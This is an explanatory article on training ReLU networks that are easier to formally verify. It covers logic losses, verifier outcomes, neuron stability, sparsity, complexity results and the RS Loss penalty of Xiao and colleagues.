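# Training neural networks that are easier to verify: ReLU stability, sparsity, weight penalties and their part in the results of logic losses

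## What a verifier reports, and what a logic loss asks of a network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that someone tries. The requirement is called a *specification*, and the program that searches for the proof is called a *verifier*. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the field started with networks that control autonomous systems. It later expanded to image classifiers, because even very accurate ones can classify an image differently after pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

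Proofs can be slow. Problems in ACAS Xu, a well-known set on aircraft collision avoidance, originally took anywhere from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Researchers have therefore tried changing how networks are trained. Some methods penalize a network for violating the specification, and a penalty derived from a logical formula is called a *logic loss*. Other methods change the network's internal structure to reduce the verifier's work, for example by setting many weights to zero. Both kinds can raise the share of specifications that a verifier proves.

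The proved share can rise because the trained network satisfies its specifications more often, or because the verifier finishes more often on specifications that would have held anyway. One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows the second effect in reverse. It uses a tool named Relusplitter to rewrite a network into one that computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The same specifications still hold, but proving them takes longer. If a rewrite can lower the proved share without changing behavior, a training method might raise it with little or no change in behavior, and a reader could not tell this from the proved share alone.

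### Networks and specifications

The networks discussed here are mostly ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector h by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, which gives z = Wh + b. Each neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), to its own entry of z, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer skips this step and outputs raw scores, called logits, usually one per class. Verifiers rely heavily on the fact that the whole network is a linear function once we know which neurons pass their values through and which output zero.

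Cordeiro and colleagues give the general form of a verification problem. A precondition P describes the allowed inputs, a postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier must decide whether Q(f(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a *counterexample*, and one counterexample is enough to show that the property does not hold.

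The most common specification is local robustness. Take an image x̂ whose correct class is c. The region is a box of radius ε around it, containing every x with |x_j − x̂_j| ≤ ε for each pixel j. The specification requires that the score y_c be at least as large as every other score throughout the box. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, every pixel may move by a tenth of the full range, all at the same time. Each test image yields its own specification, so a test set of 10,000 images yields 10,000 problems. (Other definitions of robustness are in use. Cordeiro and colleagues' version limits how far the output may move, which is a different requirement.)

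Specifications can also impose logical relations between outputs. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) photographed dice with three faces showing and trained a network to identify those faces. The network outputs six scores, one per face. A view of three faces always includes exactly one from each opposite pair. The specification therefore requires the network to predict exactly one face from each of the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4, for every image in a small box around the photograph. It doesn't require the predicted faces to be the correct ones, so a network could satisfy it and still misread the die.

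### Exact and approximate verifiers

An approximate verifier computes limits that are certain to contain every output the network can produce on the region, but these are usually wider than the true range. Suppose the specification requires y_c − y_i ≥ 0, and the smallest value of this difference on the region is 0.2. A computed lower limit of 0.05 proves the specification. If the verifier computes −0.1 instead, the result is inconclusive, even though the specification holds.

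An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases (*branching*), typically by fixing one neuron as on or off. It computes tighter limits for each case and continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the team behind the verifier PyRAT describes it as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". That qualification matters a great deal because the number of cases can double with every split.

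The strongest verifiers today combine this splitting with fast approximate limits computed on graphics processors. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points out of a possible 2,400 on the main track, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. In 2025 the order was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT. Vibecheck is new. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, about 94 percent. Marabou, the verifier that Flinkow and colleagues used for their 2026 experiments, appears in neither year's ranking. α,β-CROWN might settle a problem that Marabou leaves open.

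### Three outcomes and one identity

On each problem, a verifier with a time limit finds a proof, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. The competition awards ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". It deducts 150 points for a wrong answer.

The third outcome depends on more than the network. Time limits vary widely. In the 2026 competition, each problem about sentence classifiers had a limit of 20 seconds, and each ACAS Xu problem had 116 seconds. Flinkow and colleagues allowed 30 seconds. A faster machine, a better verifier or a longer limit will shrink the undecided share without any change to the network.

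Let p, r and u be the proved, refuted and undecided shares of a set of test problems, so that p + r + u = 1. Provided the verifier makes no mistakes, every proved specification holds and every refuted one fails. The undecided ones could go either way. The true satisfaction rate t therefore lies between two figures that anyone can read off the results:

p ≤ t ≤ p + u

The upper figure, p + u, is the *unrefuted share*, which equals 1 − r. The two figures differ by the undecided share, so a verifier that leaves 40 percent of problems undecided bounds the true rate only to within 40 percentage points.

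The proved share then splits into two factors:

proved share = unrefuted share × resolution rate

where the *resolution rate* is p / (p + u), the fraction of unrefuted problems on which the verifier completed a proof. The identity is simple arithmetic, but it separates two things that a single percentage runs together. Here is an invented case, with 100 test problems and a training method that makes a network easier to check:

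| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Unrefuted share | Resolution rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70% | 43% | 65% |
| With the new method | 60 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 86% | 65% |

Both networks satisfy the specification on 65 of the 100 problems, but the proved share doubles, so a paper could fairly report that the method doubled verified satisfaction. In the first row, 35 of the 40 undecided specifications hold, but the verifier ran out of time on them. In the second row, this happened in only five cases. The entire gain comes from a higher resolution rate. In real experiments nobody can see the last column, so the other two percentages are worth reporting.

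Real results show the same ambiguity. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed image classifiers produced by certified training, a family of methods that train against computed limits on a network's worst-case behavior. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. On the image set CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the standard network had a proved share of 66.04 percent and timed out on 6.58 percent of images, which gives an unrefuted share of 72.62 percent. A wider version had a proved share of 60.28 percent and timed out on 14.33 percent, which gives an unrefuted share of 74.61 percent. Each network's true rate lies between its proved and unrefuted shares, and the two ranges overlap, so these figures do not settle which network is more robust. The wider network is harder to finish checking, with a resolution rate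 of 81 percent against 91 percent for the standard one.

The two factors are still only a rough guide to causes. The unrefuted share is an upper bound on the true rate, so it can rise just because counterexamples have become harder to find. The resolution rate can also rise for other reasons. In the first row of the table, if a better verifier refuted the five undecided specifications that are false, the resolution rate would rise from 43 to 46 percent with no new proofs. The rate can also rise because the network's behavior has improved. If a network keeps its outputs further inside the allowed set, proofs become easier because looser limits are enough. A higher resolution rate is therefore a reason to suspect easier checking, but it does not demonstrate it.

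Verifiers also make mistakes. The 2026 organizers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT. The bounds on t from the best tools can be trusted in practice, though they could still be wrong.

### Attacks, and why surviving one is no proof

Verification is expensive, so many researchers measure satisfaction by attack. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It looks for a counterexample by climbing a loss function that is high where the specification is badly violated:

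1. Pick a starting point in the box, often at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Take a small step in that direction.
4. If the step has left the box, move each coordinate back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another point.

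If the search finds an input that violates the specification, the network fails the specification, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search visits a few dozen points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and can get stuck on a local peak or on a plateau where the gradient is zero. The competition includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, some of which contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that report a proof when a counterexample exists.

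On the main track of the 2026 competition, a plain attack found almost as many counterexamples as a leading verifier, and the hard part was completing proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then tries approximate bounds, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Some of the difference is because SuperSimple obtained results on fewer benchmarks.

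By contrast, in one of Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, networks trained with a logic loss to recognize handwritten digits survived the attack on 100 percent of test images. On a sample of those images, Marabou proved the specification for 24.2 percent and left 29.2 percent undecided. By subtraction, it refuted the specification for the remaining 46.6 percent, where the attack had found no violation.

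### From a formula to a loss

Training by gradient descent needs a number to reduce, and a logical formula is only true or false. A *differentiable logic* bridges the gap with rules that turn any formula into a function whose value says how badly the formula fails. The best-known one is DL2, which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced for both training and querying networks. Its main rules are short:

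- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), which is zero when the inequality holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product.

All losses are zero or positive. The sum of two losses is therefore zero only when both are zero, and their product is zero when either is. So the loss of a whole formula is zero exactly when the formula is true, which Fischer and colleagues state as a theorem.

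Take the opposite faces 1 and 6 of the die, and let a score above zero mean that the network predicts the face. Leaving aside ties at zero, "exactly one of the two" is the formula

(y₁ ≤ 0 or y₆ ≤ 0) and (y₁ ≥ 0 or y₆ ≥ 0)

The first bracket rules out predicting both faces and the second rules out predicting neither. DL2 translates it to

max(y₁, 0) · max(y₆, 0) + max(−y₁, 0) · max(−y₆, 0)

With y₁ = 2 and y₆ = 0.5, the network predicts both faces. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so the loss is 1. If training lowers y₆ to −0.1, both products are 0, and so is the loss. With scores of −1 and −3, the network predicts neither face, and the loss is 3.

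The operators are easy to mix up. An overview table in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) prints the product for "and" and the sum for "or", apparently by mistake. With those operators, the scores 2 and 0.5 would give (2 + 0.5) · (0 + 0) = 0, a perfect result for a network that has predicted two opposite faces.

DL2's theorem gives a guarantee only when the loss is exactly zero. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice, so the guarantee is of little use. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing the loss from, say, 0.3 to 0.1 should make the specification true more often, although in experiments it tends to.

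### The training objective

A logic loss evaluated only at the training images would say nothing about the boxes around them. Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 objective therefore uses the worst point in each box. For a network f with weights θ, training seeks the θ that minimizes the average, over training examples (x̂, ŷ), of

prediction loss(ŷ, f(x̂)) + λ · max over x in the box of logic loss(ŷ, f(x))

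The first term rewards correct answers on the original data. The second penalizes the worst violation in the box, and λ sets the balance between them. In these experiments, λ changes during training so that neither term dominates. It equals half the gradient norm of the prediction loss divided by that of the logic loss.

Computing the inner maximum exactly at every training step is infeasible, so training approximates it with PGD. Each step searches the box for an input with high loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. Training therefore targets the violations that PGD finds, while a verifier must account for every point in the box.

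DL2 also complicates the search because its loss is zero wherever the formula holds. A search that starts at such a point and tries to increase the loss has no gradient to follow, even when a violation is close by. Fischer and colleagues' original procedure avoids much of this problem by minimizing the loss of the negated formula, which stays positive while the formula holds and falls as the input approaches a violation. The 2026 objective maximizes the loss directly, which probably explains part of the perfect score on handwritten digits. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same DL2-trained networks with a loss from a different logic, the survival rate dropped from 100 to 62.7 percent.

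Neither term of the objective measures how long a proof will take. The objective doesn't penalize the number of neurons that a verifier would have to split, or the number or size of the weights. If logic-loss training makes a network easier to check, it does so as a side effect of pushing the outputs toward the specification.

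## Why some networks take longer to verify

Verification time depends partly on how many ReLU neurons the verifier has to consider as both active and inactive, and partly on how closely its approximate bounds match the network's true output range. Both depend on the weights, so training can influence them.

Below, ẑ is a neuron's input sum and z = max(ẑ, 0) is its output. A verifier first computes *pre-activation bounds*, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on ẑ over the whole input region. The verifier can replace the neuron with z = ẑ if l ≥ 0, or with z = 0 if u ≤ 0. A neuron is *stable* if its input sum never changes sign on the region. If l < 0 < u, the verifier has to treat the neuron as *unstable*.

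Unstable neurons make exact verification difficult. If every neuron is stable, the network is a single linear function on the region, and finding its worst output is a linear program, which means minimizing a linear expression under linear constraints. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites this result for networks without ReLUs, in which every neuron outputs its input sum.

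### A binary variable for each unstable neuron

One family of exact verifiers uses mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs in which some variables may take only whole values. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a standard encoding. A stable neuron needs a single equation, z = ẑ or z = 0. An unstable neuron needs four inequalities and an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

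- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ ẑ
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ ẑ. Together with z ≥ ẑ, this gives z = ẑ, and z ≥ 0 restricts the case to inputs where ẑ is not negative. When a = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0, this gives z = 0, and z ≥ ẑ restricts the case to inputs where ẑ is not positive. The two values of a therefore reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly.

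Fixing the value of every binary variable leaves an ordinary linear program, so verifying a network with k unstable neurons requires solving at most 2^k linear programs, however many stable neurons it has. The limit is 1,024 for ten unstable neurons and more than a billion for thirty. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which need branching, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching.

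Whether a neuron counts as unstable also depends on the verifier. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four hidden neurons. The first estimate places one neuron's input sum between −0.16 and 0.9. Solving linear programs raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron counts as stable and the number of possible on-off patterns falls from 16 to 8. A neuron can also become stable partway through a proof. When the verifier fixes one neuron as on or off, it narrows the set of inputs under consideration, and the input sums of other neurons may not change sign within that smaller set. The paper's verifier, VeriStable, looks for such neurons as it searches.

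### The triangle relaxation

Before branching, a verifier can try a cheaper approximation by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The problem then becomes a single linear program. The two inequalities that contain a allow the largest z when a = (ẑ − l)/(u − l), and together they reduce to

z ≤ u·(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of z against ẑ, this upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ, it encloses a triangle, which gives the *triangle relaxation* its name. The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The linear program also allows every other point in the triangle, although the neuron can't produce those combinations of input sum and output. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), no convex approximation that treats each neuron separately is more precise. Faster methods are less precise.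 For example, CROWN, after which the verifier α,β-CROWN is named, keeps only one lower line for each neuron.

The triangle has a base of −l and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. With l = −2 and u = 2 the area is 2, but with l = −0.1 and u = 2 it is 0.1. A neuron whose input range barely crosses zero therefore adds little imprecision, although it still needs a binary variable. The vertical gap between the upper line and the true ReLU is widest at ẑ = 0, where it equals −l·u/(u − l). The product l·u also appears in RS Loss, the training penalty that Xiao and colleagues designed to make neurons stable.

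### Where wide bounds come from

Take a neuron in the first layer, with ẑ = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and a box of radius ε around an input x̂. Each input can move by at most ε, so it can change ẑ by at most ε times the absolute value of its weight. In the worst case all these changes push the same way, and the limits are

ẑ(x̂) ± ε·(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

When each input can move by up to ε from the center of a box, a neuron's input sum can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. This limit is exact because the inputs can move independently. The neuron is stable when its input sum at the center of the box is at least this far from zero.

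An MNIST digit image has 784 pixels. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights average 0.05, they add up to 39.2, and with ε = 0.1 the interval for ẑ has a half-width of 3.92. The neuron is stable only if ẑ is at least 3.92 or at most −3.92 at the center of the box. With ε = 0.01, a distance of 0.392 from zero is enough. Smaller weights and fewer nonzero weights also narrow the interval, but they can move its center too. Halving all the weights and the bias halves both the half-width and the center's distance from zero, so an unstable neuron stays unstable.

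The simplest way to bound the inputs to neurons in deeper layers is to pass intervals forward one layer at a time. Baader and colleagues give a rule for this, which multiplies the current half-widths by the matrix of absolute weights to get the half-widths of the next layer's input sums. The ReLU never widens an interval, but if the absolute weights into every neuron add up to 3, the intervals can grow threefold in each layer, or 81-fold over four layers.

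After the first layer these limits are usually too wide, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for inputs that neurons share. Suppose two neurons both output x, for x between 0 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and puts the difference between −1 and 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Xiao and colleagues found that simple interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer of their MNIST networks by up to 128.5 percent. A tighter version kept the error below 0.4 percent in the first two layers and below 36.8 percent in the third.

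### A worked example with two neurons

Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons compute

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3)

The specification requires z₂ − z₁ > 0 on the whole region. The input sum of z₂ lies between 1 and 5, so z₂ is stable and equals x₁ − x₂ + 3. The input sum of z₁ lies between −2 and 2, so z₁ is unstable.

The specification holds, and the true minimum of the difference is 1. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, z₁ is zero and the difference is x₁ − x₂ + 3, which is at least 1. Elsewhere it is (x₁ − x₂ + 3) − (x₁ + x₂) = 3 − 2x₂, which is also at least 1.

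Interval bounds can't prove this. They give z₂ ≥ 1 and z₁ ≤ 2, so they only show that z₂ − z₁ is at least −1. No single input reaches that bound, because z₂ equals 1 only at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1, and z₁ equals 2 only at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

The triangle relaxation does better because it keeps track of the inputs. With l = −2 and u = 2, it gives z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, and therefore

z₂ − z₁ ≥ (x₁ − x₂ + 3) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 = x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 + 2

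The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0, at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. The specification requires more than 0, so the verifier must branch on z₁. Each branch is linear and has a minimum of 1, which completes the proof.

The *bound slack* is the gap between the true worst case and the computed one. Here it is 1 for the triangle and 2 for intervals. The next table shows what happens when only the input sum of z₁ changes.

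| Input sum of z₁ | l and u | Interval limit | Triangle limit | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ (original) | −2 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2 | −4 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the two weights leaves z₁ unstable and the true minimum at 1. The triangle's upper line becomes (x₁ + x₂)/4 + 1/2, the lower bound on the difference rises to 0.5, and the proof succeeds without branching. The network's outputs change at some other inputs, and at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the difference rises from 1 to 2. But the worst case is no better than before, so the easier proof comes entirely from less slack in the bound.

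Lowering the bias by 2 makes z₁ inactive on the whole region. The neuron then needs no binary variable or triangle relaxation, and interval bounds alone give the exact answer.

Having few unstable neurons, few nonzero weights or small bound slack makes a network faster to verify without changing whether it meets the specification. These properties are forms of *structural ease*. Keeping the outputs further inside the allowed set can also help a proof succeed, but it is not a form of structural ease.

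Small weights make verification easier only if the rest of the network doesn't cancel their effect. Suppose the network used the halved z₁ but the output layer doubled its contribution, computing z₂ − 2z₁. This would restore the original function, and the triangle limit would return to 0. The triangle's area would still be 0.5 instead of the original 2, so neither the size of individual weights nor the area of a triangle reliably measures ease of verification on its own.

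### What sparsity changes

In a linear program, the equation for a neuron's input sum has one term for each nonzero weight. A layer of 100 neurons with 784 inputs has 78,400 weights, and setting 90 percent of them to zero leaves 7,840 terms. Xiao and colleagues say that sparsity speeds up verifiers based on linear programming because the constraints contain fewer variables. If every weight leading out of a neuron is zero, the verifier can drop the neuron and its binary variable.

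Zero weights also remove terms from the interval-width formula, which can tighten the limits or make a neuron stable. In the fourth row of the table, z₁'s weight on x₂ is now zero. The neuron is still unstable, but the triangle limit now equals the true minimum.

Sparsity makes each linear program faster to solve, but every neuron that stays unstable still needs a binary variable, so the number of possible cases remains 2^k unless k falls too. Removing weights can also make the specification false. In the last row, z₁ has lost its weight on x₁ instead, and the difference is exactly 0 at x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. The two rows have the same number of nonzero weights and the same pre-activation bounds, but only one of the networks satisfies the specification.

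### How hard the problem is in general

In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors, who built the early verifier Reluplex, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In verification, the proposed solution is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The complementary task, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete.

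Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Their proof of hardness converts formulas from a logic problem called 3SAT into networks. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes at least one term in every clause true.

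1. Each variable becomes an input x. The expression ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so a condition on the output can force every input to one of these values.
2. Each clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), with 1 − x in place of x for a negated variable. This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. The network adds up the clause values. With m clauses, the sum can reach m only if some assignment satisfies all of them.

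A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3SAT quickly as well. Katz and co-authors had used a different expression in the first step, and Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepted every value between 0 and 1. (A later, extended version of the Katz paper also fixed this problem.)

Sälzer and Lange show that the verification problem is in NP by guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive and solving the linear program that remains. Trying every combination of states therefore takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Stable neurons need no guess, so it is enough to bound the number of unstable neurons, k. This number can even grow logarithmically with the network's size, because the number of combinations, 2^k, then grows only polynomially. This is the strongest theoretical argument for training networks to have few unstable neurons.

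Other simplifications offer no such guarantee. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for each of these restricted classes:

- networks with one hidden layer and one output
- networks in which no neuron has more than two nonzero input weights
- networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive

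*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) extends the first result. It shows that checking whether a network's single output stays below a fixed threshold is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer, for any input region that isn't flat.

Having few inputs makes verification easier, up to a point. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer changes state along a line in the plane. A hundred neurons therefore cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 possible on-off patterns, and a verifier could solve one linear program for each piece. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, the number of pieces grows at most like n^(h·d). This bound is about 10^17 for 5 inputs and two layers of 50 neurons, and for an image with hundreds of pixels it is too large to be useful.

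In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration as the number of inputs grows. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. It uses networks with one hidden layer, small weights and a constant number of nonzero weights per hidden neuron, so they conclude that assuming sparse and small weights doesn't help. They suggest special architectures, or training techniques that guarantee efficient verification, as possible ways around the obstacle.

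Soltanalian tested whether the hard examples depend on unnaturally precise weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias. The networks in this proof have one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and original weights between −1 and 1. They encode 3SAT formulas so that the gap between a satisfiable formula and a badly unsatisfiable one grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate, so sufficiently weak noise, here with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005), almost never changes the answer. Under a standard assumption about randomized algorithms, no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time on the noisy versions of every such network.

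### What an approximation can represent exactly

A training method could aim for networks on which the relaxation is exact, so that the verifier never has to branch. Baader and colleagues studied which functions such networks can represent. With a single input, every increasing or decreasing piecewise linear function has a ReLU network that represents it with exact interval bounds. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for every convex piecewise linear function, one whose graph never bends downward.

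Baader and colleagues prove that even for the maximum of two inputs, x and y, no finite ReLU network has exact triangle bounds on every box. For example, one network for this function computes y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2, although the true maximum is 1. Branching once on the sign of x − y makes the bounds exact, because the function is linear on each side.

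Treating several neurons together is more precise but doesn't guarantee exact bounds either. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider the tightest possible convex approximation of each layer. In their example, the first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1), which a convex approximation has to include. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the network can reach. Mao and colleagues prove that for other networks the error in the bounds can be arbitrarily large.

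They also show that adding suitable neurons can make such an approximation exact without changing the function, whereas Relusplitter's rewriting has the opposite effect. The impossibility results concern only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by some ReLU network with interval bounds as accurate as desired, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network. Baader and colleagues say that, in practice, training against interval bounds makes networks easier to certify but severely reduces their ordinary accuracy.

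### Why worst cases do not predict solve times

Most of these results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Duong and colleagues compare verifiers to programs that solve logic problems such as 3SAT, which handle very large instances in practice even though their worst-case running time is exponential. α,β-CROWN's results in the 2026 competition fit this comparison, since many of the networks had far too many on-off patterns to enumerate.

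A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k cases to check, but verifiers rarely need to visit them all, because they stop exploring a branch as soon as their bounds prove the specification there. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that reducing the number of unstable neurons lowers the maximum number of cases exponentially. A network with 100 unstable neurons may need no branching if its bounds are tight, while one with 20 may need thousands of branches. If a training method removes ten unstable neurons, the maximum falls by a factor of 1,024, but the solve time might barely change if the verifier would never have branched on those ten.

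Soltanalian states the same limitation for the noise result. The theorem doesn't predict running times for networks trained on real data, and it doesn't rule out fast algorithms when few neurons are unstable or training produces large margins.

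## Adding sparsity and stability one step at a time: the 2019 experiment of Xiao and co-authors

If unstable neurons and dense weights slow a verifier down, training a network to have fewer of both should make verification faster. Xiao and colleagues at MIT tested this in a paper posted in 2018 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019. They started with ordinary adversarial training and added four methods, one at a time: a penalty on weight size, removal of very small weights, removal of rarely needed ReLUs, and RS Loss, a new penalty on unstable neurons. At each step they reported how many neurons were unstable, how long the verifier ran and how many specifications it proved.

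### The verifier

Two members of the group had already helped to build the verifier, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. It uses the mixed-integer encoding described earlier. In the build stage, it computes bounds for every ReLU, first by interval arithmetic and then, if the sign of its input is still undetermined, by solving linear programs. In the solve stage, it passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver. On small MNIST networks it was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, and Xiao and colleagues knew of no faster exact verifier.

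Tjeng and colleagues noticed that the total number of ReLUs was a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. Two of their MNIST networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable neurons on an average image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A much larger network with 48,064 ReLUs had only 312 unstable neurons and took 46 seconds.

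They also tried deleting weights from a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Setting the smallest 80 percent of first-layer weights and 25 percent of output weights to zero cut the mean verification time from 312 to 70 seconds. The proved share rose from 69.2 to 81.7 percent, while the unrefuted share fell from 85.6 to 85.0 percent. They then scaled up the remaining weights to keep the sum of absolute weights in each layer the same. This should leave the average width of the hidden neurons' intervals roughly unchanged, so the speedup probably came from having fewer terms in the equations rather than from tighter bounds.

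Tjeng and colleagues ended their paper with two suggestions for training: a penalty that makes more neurons stable, and a more principled way to make weights sparse. Xiao and co-authors tested both in their 2019 experiment.

### Deriving RS Loss

For a neuron with nonzero pre-activation bounds l and u, the product sign(l)·sign(u) is 1 if the neuron is stable and −1 if it is unstable. The negative of this product would be a natural penalty, but a small change to the weights almost never flips the sign of a bound, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't use it.

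Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The product of the two signs equals the sign of the product, sign(l·u).
2. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth version of the sign function. It rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero.
3. Adding 1 to l·u moves the steepest point from l·u = 0, the border between stable and unstable, to l·u = −1, where neurons are still unstable.

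The penalty for one neuron is then −tanh(1 + l·u). RS Loss is the sum of this penalty over all the ReLUs, and training adds it, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the main loss. The next table gives some values. The slope column shows how fast the penalty falls as l·u rises, and the last column gives the area of the triangle relaxation.

| l and u | l·u | Penalty | Slope | Triangle area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
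| −2 and 3 | −6 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 3 |
| −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.635 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| −0.1 and 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.757 | 0.43 | 0.005 |
| 0 and 2 (stable) | 0 | −0.762 | 0.42 | none |
| 1 and 3 (stable) | 3 | −0.999 | 0.001 | none |

The RS Loss penalty hardly affects very unstable neurons. With l = −1 and u = 1, raising l by a small amount lowers the penalty by the same amount. With l = −2 and u = 3, the same change has about 1/1,800 of the effect. If most neurons start with wide intervals around zero, RS Loss does almost nothing to change them.

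A later experiment fits this prediction. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained small networks whose input region was the whole domain of a function, so the intervals were wide. In one set of networks with 125 hidden neurons, RS Loss left about 123 unstable. At the same penalty weight, a penalty equal to the smaller of −l and u left about 54. This penalty has a constant slope however wide the interval is, and Tsay suggests that RS Loss did worse because its gradient is weaker.

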